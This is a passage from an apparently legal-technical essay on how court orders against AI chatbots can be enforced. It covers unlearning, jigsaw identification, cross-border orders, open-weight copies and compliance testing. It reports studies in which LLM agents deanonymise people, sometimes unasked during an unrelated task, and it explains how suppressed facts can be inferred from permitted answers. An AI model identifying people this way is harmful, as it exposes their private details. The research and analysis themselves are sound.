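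In other tests of repeated unlearning, the results depended on the method. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) put a model through four rounds of forgetting news articles. With SimNPO, the model lost 37.1 per cent of the knowledge it should have kept between the first round and the last. An added term reduced that figure to 3 per cent, but the model's forgetting score then fell by 28.1 per cent. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) kept its model close to a retrained one through five rounds of 80 TOFU questions each. *Operationalising the Right to be Forgotten in LLMs* (Kurt and Afli, 2026) uses "sequential" to mean two phases of training, the first to stabilise what the model should keep and the second to suppress the sensitive text. Its results therefore have little to do with long series of requests, and they come from GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, which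 are tiny by current standards.

*ICCU* (2026) describes updating a model after every request as impractical and assumes that a provider will process requests in periodic rounds. That might meet the GDPR's time limit of about a month, but a provider facing an injunction that takes effect at once would need a filter until the next round.

Undoing one deletion when an order ends is also difficult. If the provider restores a copy of the weights from before that deletion, it loses all later deletions and has to repeat them.

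Engineers have to repeat the work for each new model. They can exclude the documents they know about from the new training data, but new copies will have appeared, and a method tuned for one model may fail on the next, as Mahmood and colleagues found with the smaller Llama. Even an ordinary update to the existing model can bring forgotten facts back, because it involves further training. Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that tests on a model are not enough to show that the information stays out of a whole service after later updates.

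It is unclear whether any provider has used unlearning to meet a legal request. *What Should LLMs Forget?* reported in 2025 that providers typically rely on filters and retrieval. In its known responses, OpenAI filtered names out of ChatGPT's answers and promised the Dutch complainant only that it would filter future training data.

### When nobody wrote the claim

Unlearning needs a forget set, which is a collection of examples of what the model should forget. The 2009 reports can serve as the forget set for Berg's conviction, but there may be no texts to use for the bribery claim.

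Unlearning should produce a model that resembles one trained without the forget set. If no training document accused Berg of taking bribes, the forget set is empty, and a model trained without it is the original model. By that definition, the provider has nothing left to unlearn, even though its chatbot still makes the accusation. Retraining wouldn't reliably help either, since the new model could make the same guess.

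Xu and colleagues note that requests that don't correspond to any known training records need an explicit target and a separate standard of success. Engineers could write the accusation themselves and use gradient ascent or NPO to make it less probable. But as the example with three words showed, probability taken from one continuation goes to the others. A model that becomes less likely to write that Berg took bribes may become more likely to write that she stole drugs, a new false claim that the order doesn't mention.

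They could instead train the model to answer that it has no information about any bribery. Ren and colleagues count this as suppression. It may satisfy an injunction, but it adds a behaviour to the model without removing any data.

The two orders could also interact. If the model guesses at bribes because it has learned of the conviction, removing the conviction from the weights may make those guesses less common. If press reports about the bribery order end up in the next model's training data, they could make them more common.

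## Facts that can be worked out from other facts

Even if a provider completely removes Anna Berg's conviction from its model and blocks every answer that states it, a user may still be able to work it out from other answers. Courts faced this problem long before chatbots, when press reports left out a protected name but gave enough detail for readers to guess it. Lawyers call this jigsaw identification.

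### How courts judge a jigsaw

A clear example is *Her Majesty's Advocate against Craig Murray* (2021), a decision of the High Court of Justiciary, Scotland's highest criminal court. In March 2020 Alex Salmond, a former First Minister of Scotland, stood trial for alleged sexual offences against several women and was acquitted on every charge. The trial court forbade anyone to publish the women's names or "any information likely to disclose" their identity. Craig Murray, a retired diplomat, wrote about the case on his blog. The High Court found him in contempt because his articles and a tweet contained details likely to identify four of the women.

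The court in Murray's case asked whether the material was objectively likely to lead to identification. "Likely" means there is a real risk, even if the chance is below 50%. It is enough if a section of the public, such as colleagues, could work out the name. Murray's intentions did not matter, except perhaps to the penalty, and neither did whether other media had published the same details. A provider judged by this test could not defend itself by saying that it meant no harm or that the facts were already online.

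The judges also read Murray's articles together. One mentioned a task a woman had done that few others were likely to have done. Another, a day later, described part of her job and named her line manager. The two articles together were likely to identify her. In another woman's case, a physical detail and a line manager's name were too vague to identify her, because that manager was responsible for more than 30 people.

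English courts use the same definition of "likely". In 2022 Mr Justice Chamberlain stopped the BBC from identifying an MI5 source accused of domestic violence. Jaffa Law's *Jigsaw ID revisited* (2022) quotes his warning that the risk of people combining facts to identify someone must not "justify a blanket prohibition" on publishing every such fact.

### When permitted answers imply a forbidden one

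An order against a fact *p* fails if the answers that the chatbot may still give imply *p*. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, put this in terms of a "deductive closure", which is a set of facts together with everything that follows from them. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts removed from it and R the rules of inference. They call *p* "deeply unlearned" if

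p ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Here K \ U is what remains of K without U, Ω is the deductive closure, and ∉ means "is not in". A chatbot's users also know things themselves. If B stands for a user's own knowledge, the provider has to meet a stricter condition:

p ∉ Ω((K \ U) ∪ B, R)

The symbol ∪ combines the two sets. The provider doesn't know B, which varies between users. Courts ask only whether there is a real risk, so an inference can breach an order even if it isn't logically certain.

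### What the provider would have to withhold about Anna Berg

Suppose Berg was one of twelve pharmacists in the town of Norrvik when a court convicted her of forging prescriptions. The order forbids linking her name to the conviction, but the chatbot may still state each of these facts:

- Berg worked as a pharmacist in Norrvik in 2009.
- The pharmacy regulator suspended her from 2009 to 2012.
- Her name is missing from the register of pharmacists for 2010 and 2011.
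- Her year of birth is 1968.
- In 2009 a court convicted a 41-year-old Norrvik pharmacist, whom the newspaper did not name, of forging prescriptions.
- The regulator suspends pharmacists for three years only after a criminal conviction.

Assume that none of the other eleven pharmacists was 41 or left the register in those years. Four combinations then reveal the conviction:

| Facts the user combines | What the user can conclude |
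|---|---|
| Suspension, regulator's rule | A court convicted Berg of something |
| Workplace, suspension, court report | Berg is very probably the pharmacist in the report |
| Workplace, gap in the register, court report | Berg is probably the pharmacist in the report |
| Workplace, year of birth, court report | Berg is the pharmacist in the report |

No single fact appears in all four rows, so the provider has to withhold at least two. It could withhold the court report and the regulator's rule, but neither mentions Berg, so a filter that looks for her name would miss both. Without the rule, the chatbot also could no longer explain how the regulator disciplines pharmacists. The provider could instead withhold her workplace and her suspension, but her customers know where she works.

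A customer who has also read the court report can work out the conviction from any one of three facts: the suspension, the gap in the register or the year of birth. To hide that one conviction, the provider would have to withhold all three. Customers can work those out from other facts too. For example, the year Berg left school reveals her approximate age. In the family relationships that Wu and colleagues studied, protecting one fact could mean removing more than ten others.

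### Models that supply the missing piece

A language model can make such inferences itself, from details that most people would not notice. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of residence. In one invented example from the paper, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for that traffic manoeuvre.

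GPT-4's first guess about a commenter's attributes was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2 per cent. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. When they used a commercial tool to delete place names, dates, ages and similar details from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on where people lived fell from about 86 to 55 per cent. The deletions reduced accuracy most when the comments stated an attribute openly and least in the cases that people had found hardest, where it fell by only 7.7 percentage points.

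A model can also infer facts during training that its training examples don't state. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), gave five large cities code names and trained GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the 25,225 training examples revealed the real name of a coded city. Afterwards the model could identify "City 50337" as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed.

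A provider that deletes every document about Berg's conviction before training therefore can't be sure the new model won't infer the conviction. The danger is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. The experiment used 5,045 examples for each city, far more than the number of documents likely to mention a small-town pharmacist, and the researchers call the ability unreliable. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, so today's models may do better than GPT-4.

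### Removing the facts that support a fact

*UnUnlearning* (2024) uses a toy example to explain why removing a fact may not be enough. Even if engineers remove the concept of a tiger completely, a model can reconstruct it from what it has learned about cats, stripes and large animals. If they also remove the concept of stripes, the model can no longer recognise a zebra.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules, for example that a husband's child is also his wife's child. They applied four unlearning methods to four models, trying to remove one relationship at a time along with enough others that no one could deduce it. No method removed at least 80 per cent of the necessary facts while preserving at least 80 per cent of the rest. The best result preserved 77 per cent, which is a large loss of other facts for the sake of forgetting one.

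*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tested whether unlearned facts could still be recovered through six kinds of indirect question. After unlearning with one method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 63.5 per cent of its original accuracy on questions that link facts in a chain, but only 27.6 per cent on questions that require reasoning backwards from a consequence. A backwards question might be whether Berg could have had a clean record, given that the regulator suspended her. A provider that tested only direct questions and simple chains would miss much of what the model could still reveal.

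Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove as few supporting facts as possible. Their software searches the model for chains of facts that imply the target. It gives each fact a weight, which is higher if the model is more confident of the fact, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it has found. They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 4 31B, with NPO and a penalty for damage to other knowledge.

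| Facts removed | How far the supporting chains weakened (0 to 1) | Answers about nearby facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the cheapest set that breaks the chains | 0.58 | 84% |

The same approach worked better on Qwen3.5 27B, where it scored 0.88 and left 89 per cent of nearby answers unchanged. But when the researchers raised the number of targets from 50 to 200, the average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They suggest the search may have missed more chains for the added targets. The search also covers only facts the model has learned, so it can't account for a court report that a user has read elsewhere.

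In their survey, Xu and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to have removed a fact should list the ways it could be reconstructed and test each one. In Berg's case, the provider could list the four combinations in the example but could not be sure these were the only ones.

### How identification became cheap

*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether language models could name the people in anonymised Swiss court decisions. The models did well on anonymised Wikipedia articles but struggled with the decisions, and the paper called the risk of identification "minimal" for the time being in the vast majority of cases.

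Agents can now search the web for the facts they need to infer a suppressed one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, with the links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published without their names, although the researchers could not fully verify those matches.

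An agent may identify somebody even when the user hasn't asked it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents pairs of invented records, one anonymous and one with names, and set them an ordinary analytical task. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers also repeated a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings from Netflix. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user among 1,000 people 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the original hand-built method.

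Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether models could name 822 real people from artificial interviews based on public information about them. The five best set-ups each named 47 to 48 per cent. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42 per cent of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95 per cent. Part of that gap is due to the older model's small size. When the researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in the sample, at least one model still named the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews.

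These results weaken the assumption that identifying people takes too much work for anyone to do it routinely, but they don't directly contradict the Swiss study. In the two studies where people's identities were known, everyone had revealed a lot about themselves online, while people in court decisions may have left few traces. Courts that publish anonymised judgments would learn more if somebody repeated the Swiss test with a current agent.

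Wen and Li's results also show that a provider could prevent many identifications by keeping the relevant pages from the agent. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the agent gave the right answer 91.2 per cent of the time. But three open-weight models named 15 to 28 per cent of the people without searching. For the two strongest of these, blocking the pages would prevent only about half of the successful identifications.

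### Whether the law demands this much

A provider could reply that no court expects it to hide every clue. When Google delists the report that names Berg, it leaves the register, the regulator's rules and the anonymous court report in its results, and nobody considers that a breach. Mr Justice Chamberlain warned against banning every piece of a jigsaw, and the Munich court refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw.

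This reply is convincing for an order that works like delisting or that forbids a false claim. It is weaker for an anonymity order like the one Murray breached, which covered any information likely to reveal a name. Under an order worded that way, publishing the individual pieces of information can be unlawful, even if others have already published them.

A chatbot also differs from a search engine if it draws the conclusion itself. Suppose a user asks who the Norrvik pharmacist in the 2009 court report was, and the chatbot checks the register and replies "Anna Berg". The answer links her name to the conviction, which the order forbids, even if no source ever made the link. If other courts follow the Munich court in treating generated text as the provider's own statement, the provider can't blame the register or the newspaper.

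It is harder to say what should happen if the chatbot puts the suspension, the register and the court report in one paragraph but doesn't state the conclusion. The *Google Spain* judges' objection to a "structured overview" of a person would apply here too. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their agents used. But the agents cost less than an investigator, and Berg's privacy may have depended on nobody thinking it worthwhile to hire one.

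A court might also read a chatbot's answers together, as the Scottish judges read Murray's articles, since one provider is responsible for all the answers. That seems reasonable within a single conversation. Combining answers given to different users would be much harsher, because the provider would then have to consider everything its chatbot had ever said about Berg.

A more realistic duty would be to stop the chatbot from matching an unnamed person in one source with a named person in another. The provider could write this as a general instruction that does not mention Berg. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, the average rate of correct identification on their sample fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. The rate ranged from zero with two set-ups to 58 per cent with another. Of the answers that withheld the name, 58 per cent still described the person in detail, sometimes well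 enough for a reader to find the name with one search. The provider would therefore have to check the description as well as the name.

Such an instruction could also stop a historian from identifying the author of an anonymous pamphlet, and Ko and colleagues found that a similar privacy instruction made their agents worse at their task. It would not stop a user from asking about Berg's suspension on Monday and the regulator's rule on Tuesday, then drawing the conclusion herself. A court that took Mr Justice Chamberlain's warning seriously would probably not hold the provider responsible for that.

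## Conflicting orders across borders, and copies outside the provider's control

A Finnish court can forbid a chatbot from revealing Anna Berg's conviction to her neighbours. Courts disagree about whether one country's judges can also decide what the chatbot shows a reader in Chicago, who normally uses the same model. Search engines faced this problem first and now apply most delistings based on the user's apparent location.

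### From national websites to users' locations

In May 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to apply each delisting to every version of its search engine. Google had been removing links only from its versions for EU countries, such as google.fr, so a user in Paris could find a delisted page by switching to google.com. Google then offered geoblocking, which would hide the link from anyone who appeared to be searching from the requester's country, whichever version they used. CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

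In *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the EU Court of Justice found that EU lawmakers had not required links to be removed worldwide. The court still accepted much of CNIL's argument. It agreed that only worldwide removal would protect people completely, because a link opened outside the EU can immediately affect a person inside it, and that EU lawmakers could therefore require it. Many countries do not recognise a right to delisting or approach it differently, and EU regulators have no procedure for weighing privacy against the interests of readers elsewhere.

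Google did have to remove links for users throughout the EU, at least in principle. The GDPR applies directly in every member state. It replaced a directive that national governments had put into law in different ways, as *From Search Engines to Large Language Models* (Serdaroglu, 2025) explains. The judges added that the public's interest in access to a page can still vary between member states, so regulators may have to negotiate a common decision.

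Google's measures must prevent users in the EU from reaching the link through a search for the person's name, or "at the very least" seriously discourage them. Google can therefore comply even if a user who hides her location still finds the link, provided that most people would not go to that trouble.

The ruling also left national courts and regulators free to order worldwide removal after weighing the interests involved. CNIL had not weighed them, and France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in March 2020. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the Facebook case, the EU judges also allowed national courts to issue worldwide orders within the limits of international law.

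### The Canadian order and the American reply

Equustek, a small maker of networking equipment in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to build a rival device. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and continued selling through its websites. Google removed more than 300 of them from google.ca, but new ones kept appearing. Most of Datalink's sales were also outside Canada. In June 2014 a judge ordered Google to delist the websites worldwide.

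The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017 by seven votes to two. Justice Abella reasoned that a court with authority over a company can control its conduct anywhere in the world if a narrower order would not work. A ban limited to google.ca would not have affected foreign customers, and Canadians could have got around it. Google only had to act where it controlled its search engine, and it admitted that this was easy.

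Google objected that obeying might break another country's law. Justice Abella called this theoretical, because Google accepted that most countries would probably treat the sale of pirated products as unlawful. If Google found evidence of a real conflict, it could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order. She also pointed out that the order concerned unlawful sales and was not, on its face, an order to remove speech. A worldwide order to suppress Berg's conviction would be an order to remove speech.

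The two dissenting judges thought the order was effectively permanent. They also objected that it bound an innocent third party, that nobody had shown it worked, and that Equustek had other remedies, such as pursuing Datalink's assets in France.

Google took the dispute to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, where Equustek filed no opposition. The court's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017) blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. Judge Davila relied only on Section 230, which he found applied because Datalink had provided the information and an order to remove links to it treated Google as its publisher. He did not decide whether the order also violated the First Amendment or comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' legal systems.

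Judge Davila's reasoning might not help a chatbot provider. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, but the Munich judges treated an AI Overview as Google's own text. If American courts took the same view, Google would have to rely on the First Amendment argument that he left open.

Google then went back to British Columbia to have the order changed, but a judge there refused in April 2018. The refusal rested on much the same distinction that Proskauer's *California Court Enjoins Canadian Court's Global De-Listing Order to Google* (2017) quotes, between restricting a party's exercise of its rights and requiring that party to break the law. American law allowed Google to list Datalink's websites but did not require it to.

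### The Australian notice to X

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a Sydney church. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online content, ordered the social network X to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. X agreed to geoblock the posts in Australia. The Commissioner replied that many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country, and asked the court to make X hide the posts from users worldwide.

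In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia agreed with her that geoblocking was not fully effective. The law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the video from users in Australia, and Justice Kennett read this to include everyone physically there, even if their connection showed another location.

The judge nevertheless refused to extend a temporary injunction, because he thought the law could not reasonably require worldwide removal. X could easily have justified removing the posts voluntarily, as other platforms had done, and would have broken no American law. But under the Commissioner's reading, an Australian official would decide what people with no connection to Australia could see. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce such an order, and people could still find the video on other platforms. The Commissioner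 dropped the case in June 2024, so the judge's view remains provisional.

### What the SPEECH Act protects

The United States already had a general rule about foreign defamation judgments, the *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010), known as the SPEECH Act. Congress passed it in response to people who sued American authors in countries with stricter libel laws. In the best-known case, a Saudi businessman sued the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld in London over a book that had sold about 23 copies in England.

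Under the Act, an American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost in an American court. The foreign court's authority over the defendant must also meet American standards of due process. If the defendant runs an online service, the judgment must be consistent with Section 230. The person seeking enforcement has to prove all this, and normally pays the other side's legal fees if the attempt fails on one of these grounds.

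A provider can defend itself in Munich without giving up these protections. It can also ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable, but it then has the burden of proof.

The Act covers only final judgments, so it probably doesn't apply to the Munich order, which came from urgent proceedings. It is also limited to defamation and similar claims, including claims that speech caused emotional distress or damaged someone's reputation. It might therefore cover an order about Berg's conviction, but an order based on data protection law could fall outside it.

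More importantly, the Act binds only American courts. A German court can still fine Google and collect the money from Google's assets in Germany. A provider with an office, customers and bank accounts in a country has good reason to obey that country's courts, regardless of how an American court rules on the order.

### How far orders against AI companies extend

Google asked the Munich court, LG München I, to limit its order to Germany. The court refused in paragraph 84 of the judgment, because the EU regulation that gave it authority over the cross-border dispute also requires other member states to recognise its decisions. The order therefore has no stated territorial limit, but the court's reason supports applying the ban only within the EU, so in Vienna but not in Chicago.

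The Hamburg judges in the Campact case took more care to connect the dispute to Germany. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, they based their authority on a particular post, which Grok wrote in German for German users about a German association, and not on Grok's availability in Germany. That basis gives them a weaker claim to authority over an English answer to a user in Canada, even if it repeats the same false statement.

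A Turkish order of 9 July 2025 was narrower. A court in Ankara blocked access in Turkey to about 50 of Grok's posts on X, some of which insulted President Erdoğan. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. The posts had addresses, so the authorities could block them much like web pages, but the order did not prevent Grok from composing new insults.

Courts in India and Brazil have issued orders against online platforms that reach further, although these concerned what users posted. In 2019 the Delhi High Court ordered Facebook, Google and Twitter to remove defamatory material about the yoga guru Baba Ramdev worldwide if it was uploaded from India. For material uploaded elsewhere, they only had to block access in India. The platforms appealed. The court's rule is hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody uploads its answers, and a user in Delhi might receive one from a server in Singapore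 running a model trained in Oregon.

In February 2025 a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the American video site Rumble to block a Brazilian commentator who lived in the United States. Rumble asked a federal judge in Florida to halt the Brazilian orders, arguing that they would censor what Americans could watch. She found that Brazil had not properly served the orders, so Rumble did not have to obey them in the United States and there was nothing to halt. She did not decide whether they would have been enforceable if Brazil had followed the right procedure.

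### What a provider can change for one country

An output filter can depend on the user's country. The service can check answers about Anna Berg for her conviction when the user is in Finland and skip that check when the user is in the United States. Retrieval can also use one list of excluded pages for Finland and another for everywhere else. The provider can also insert the instruction about Berg only into conversations that seem to come from Finland.

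A provider can withdraw a feature or the entire service from a country. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. That dispute concerned the whole service. A provider that left Finland to protect one pharmacist's secret would deprive millions of people of its chatbot.

The weights are much harder to vary by country. Providers usually run identical copies of a model in several data centres, so if engineers remove Berg's conviction from the model, American users lose access to it there too. The provider could keep a separate version for Finland or load a small set of extra weights for Finnish users. Either way, it would have to test the Finnish version, repeat the work after each update and make sure that no Finnish question reached the ordinary model. With hundreds of orders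 from dozens of countries, this would become unmanageable. An order to change the weights may therefore have worldwide effects that the court did not intend.

### When the service gets the country wrong

A service usually estimates a user's country from her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection. A Finn using a VPN may seem to be in Sweden. An employee in Helsinki may seem to be in Germany because her company sends its internet traffic through its head office. A Finnish tourist in Chicago may seem to be in the United States on the hotel's wi-fi but in Finland on her phone's mobile data, because mobile networks often route data through the customer's home country.

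Even a very good filter does nothing for users whom the service puts in the wrong country. Let *m* be the share of questions from Finland that seem to come from elsewhere. Let *e* be the probability that an answer states the conviction despite the filter, and *q* the probability that it does so without one. The leak rate in Finland is

(1 − *m*)*e* + *mq*

Suppose *m* is 3 per cent, *e* is 1 per cent and *q* is 40 per cent. Out of 10,000 questions from Finland, the filter will miss about 97 leaks, and another 120 will never go through it. Improving the filter would not prevent those 120.

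Applying the filter worldwide would reduce the 120 leaks to about three. If people outside Finland ask 2,000 questions about Berg, it would also withhold the conviction from about 780 answers that were lawful where the users read them, or between six and seven for each leak prevented. For a film star with 90,000 questions from abroad, the same calculation gives 300 lawful answers per leak. Worldwide suppression therefore affects far fewer lawful answers when few people abroad have heard of the person.

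The provider could combine several signals, such as the IP address, the billing country and the language of the question. Someone who asks in Finnish about a Finnish pharmacist is quite likely to be in Finland, even if her connection seems to come from Virginia. But this would also restrict Finnish speakers in the United States, and it would require the provider to collect or use more information about its users to protect Berg's privacy.

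Saved answers can also cross borders. A user in Chicago who lawfully reads about the conviction can open the saved conversation after she flies home, or send a link to a friend in Helsinki. The provider would have to check stored answers when it displays them, as well as new answers when the model writes them.

Business customers are a bigger gap. A travel company in Dublin might use the provider's programming interface to run a chatbot for customers in 30 countries. The provider sees requests from the company's server and may not know where any of the customers are. The provider could require the company to pass on each customer's country, but it would have to trust the answer. It could instead apply the Finnish rule to every request from the company, but that would bring back worldwide suppression for all the company's customers. OpenAI's name filters did not cover the programming interface.

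### Three countries and one conviction

Suppose a Finnish court forbids the provider to link Anna Berg to her conviction. The First Amendment protects making that link in the United States. Berg has since moved to England, where she has received threats, and a judge there forbids anyone to disclose that the Finnish order exists.

To respect all three positions, the chatbot would have to give three different answers. It would leave out the conviction when answering a user in Finland. It could tell a user in the United States about both the conviction and the order, and a user in England only about the conviction. The table compares this kind of geoblocking with the alternatives.

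| Response | Finnish ban on the conviction | American protection for publishing it | English ban on disclosing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the conviction and the order worldwide | Obeys it, apart from ordinary leaks | Normally breaks no law, but keeps lawful information from Americans | Leaves no differences between countries to compare |
| Geoblock each fact where a court forbids it | Obeys it, except when the service gets the country wrong | Gives Americans the full answer | Lets people compare answers from different countries and guess that an order exists |
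| Withdraw the chatbot from Finland | Obeys it, except for people who get around the block | Gives Americans the full answer | Leaves the provider unable to explain why it left |

Worldwide suppression looks safest for the provider because the First Amendment stops the American government from silencing the provider but doesn't require a chatbot to tell anyone about Anna Berg. Google lost in British Columbia on the same reasoning. Under worldwide suppression, American readers would lose the information even though no American court had considered whether they should.

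Some conflicts are harder to avoid. A company cannot obey both an order to delete data and an order to keep it. In January 2025, when the news agency ANI was asking the Delhi High Court to make OpenAI delete ANI's articles, OpenAI told the court that it had to preserve its training data because of lawsuits in the United States. In August 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments might violate consumer protection law. If American courts accepted that theory, suppressing facts worldwide would also become legally risky.

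Google sends many of the removal requests it receives to Lumen, a public archive, but because of the English order, it could not send the Finnish order there without risking contempt in England. An American newspaper could still report on the order. The chatbot might then fetch its article for an English user, so the provider would have to block it in England as well.

Something similar happened to news organisations in December 2018, when a jury in Melbourne convicted Cardinal George Pell of child sexual abuse. A judge had forbidden reports of the case to protect a second trial, but foreign outlets reported the verdict. The Daily Beast, an American news website, blocked Australian readers from its story. Twelve Australian media companies later received fines totalling A$1.1 million for coverage that alluded to the verdict, while the foreign outlets were not punished. Australia's High Court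 quashed Pell's conviction in 2020, but a model trained on the early foreign reports could still state the verdict without mentioning the acquittal.

### Whether one court should decide for everyone

Supporters of worldwide orders can point out that geoblocking often fails to protect people even in their own country. If a Finnish employer can read about Berg's conviction by switching on a VPN, the court's decision does little for Berg. An employer in Chicago who learns of the conviction can also harm her as much as one in Helsinki. The Supreme Court of Canada also thought it unfair to make Equustek prove, country by country, that its order was lawful. The company that controls the system is better placed to find any conflicts and ask the court for an exception.

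Opponents argue that a country should not decide what the rest of the world may read. If every court could make worldwide orders, chatbots could state only what no country forbids. EFF, a digital rights group that took part in the Canadian case, warns in *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017) of a "race to the bottom" in which countries with weak protection for speech control what everyone can read online. A worldwide version of the Turkish order would have stopped Americans from reading insults to President Erdoğan. If the Finnish court claims this power over Berg's conviction, it is hard to explain why the Turkish court shouldn't have it too.

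The objection is strongest when the information is true. Countries disagree about how long a person's conviction should stay public, and a Finnish judge has no obvious authority to settle that question for Americans. Worldwide suppression is easier to justify for the false claim that Berg took bribes, because readers in Chicago lose no accurate information if the chatbot stops making it. A provider might well choose to remove it everywhere. But a court can also call a true accusation false to protect a powerful person, so enforcing every foreign finding of falsehood would be dangerous. The SPEECH Act guards against this by letting American courts examine the law behind the finding.

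### When anyone can download the model

All these choices work only if the provider controls the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so a court order cannot ensure that every copy runs with the provider's filter.

In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had generated a false rape allegation against her and links that did not support it. At the start of November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models, and said Gemma was meant for developers, not for answering consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the programming interface, and people who had downloaded it kept their copies. No court had ordered the withdrawal, but an order against Google would not have removed the downloaded copies either.

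A court could order the publisher of an open-weight model to stop distributing a version that states Berg's conviction. The publisher could then release a new version without the fact and ask users to switch, but it could not force them to and often would not know who they were. The new version might even expose the secret, because anyone with both versions could ask them the same questions and look for answers that had changed.

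A court could also issue an order against the websites that host the files. The Canadian judges compared Google to a warehouse that stores a defendant's goods. A court can order the warehouse not to ship them even though it has done nothing wrong. The comparison fits a website that stores weights fairly well. EU law generally protects such a host until it learns of illegal material, which it must then act quickly to remove. Under Section 230, an American host would have a strong defence because somebody else supplied the file.

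A host can delete a model file at a known address as easily as Google can remove a link. But it can't find Berg's conviction by inspecting the model's billions of numbers, so it would have to run the model and ask about her. If the output included the conviction, the host could only remove the entire model, along with all its unrelated capabilities. A court would probably consider that disproportionate for one true fact about one person.

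People also train the copies on new material, compress them to run on smaller computers or merge them with other models, then publish the results under new names. Hosts can find exact copies by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the checksum. Testing each derived model for the conviction would be slow. Compression can also bring back a fact that unlearning seemed to have removed.

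Equustek's victory would not help Berg much here. The Canadian judges called Google the "determinative player" because Datalink could not stay in business without appearing in Google's search results. No single host has that power over a model with copies on thousands of computers. The judges also said that an order would be unfair if it had no realistic prospect of preventing the harm. That principle justified extending the order against Google worldwide, but it counts against ordering a host to delete one copy among thousands.

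A court can do more about companies that use a copy to serve the public. If a recruitment firm builds a chatbot on a downloaded model, the firm becomes the provider and can add its own filter. The Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible for its chatbot's answers, although nobody at the company had written them. Berg would have to find and notify each of these firms, much as Max Mosley had to find each new copy of his pictures.

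Private use of a downloaded model is almost beyond a court's reach. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's open weights and run them at home, and the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. A small model on a laptop is unlikely to have memorised an obscure pharmacist's conviction, but it could find the old newspaper report if its owner let it search the web. A court could act against the owner if she published the answer, as it could against anyone else, but if she only read it on her own screen, it is hard to say who disclosed the conviction or to whom.

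## How compliance can be checked

Anna Berg's lawyer can check whether a search engine has delisted a page by searching once for Berg's name. If a chatbot's provider says it has suppressed Berg's conviction, the lawyer can only ask the chatbot questions and estimate from its answers how often it would reveal the conviction.

How to check compliance depends on the order. A model's answers directly show whether its provider is obeying an injunction against stating a fact, but they may be misleading when the order is to erase data, because a filter can hide a criminal conviction that the model's weights still contain.

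### What a clean test proves

Suppose the lawyer collects *n* answers and none of them leaks the conviction. If the true leak rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on the leak rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

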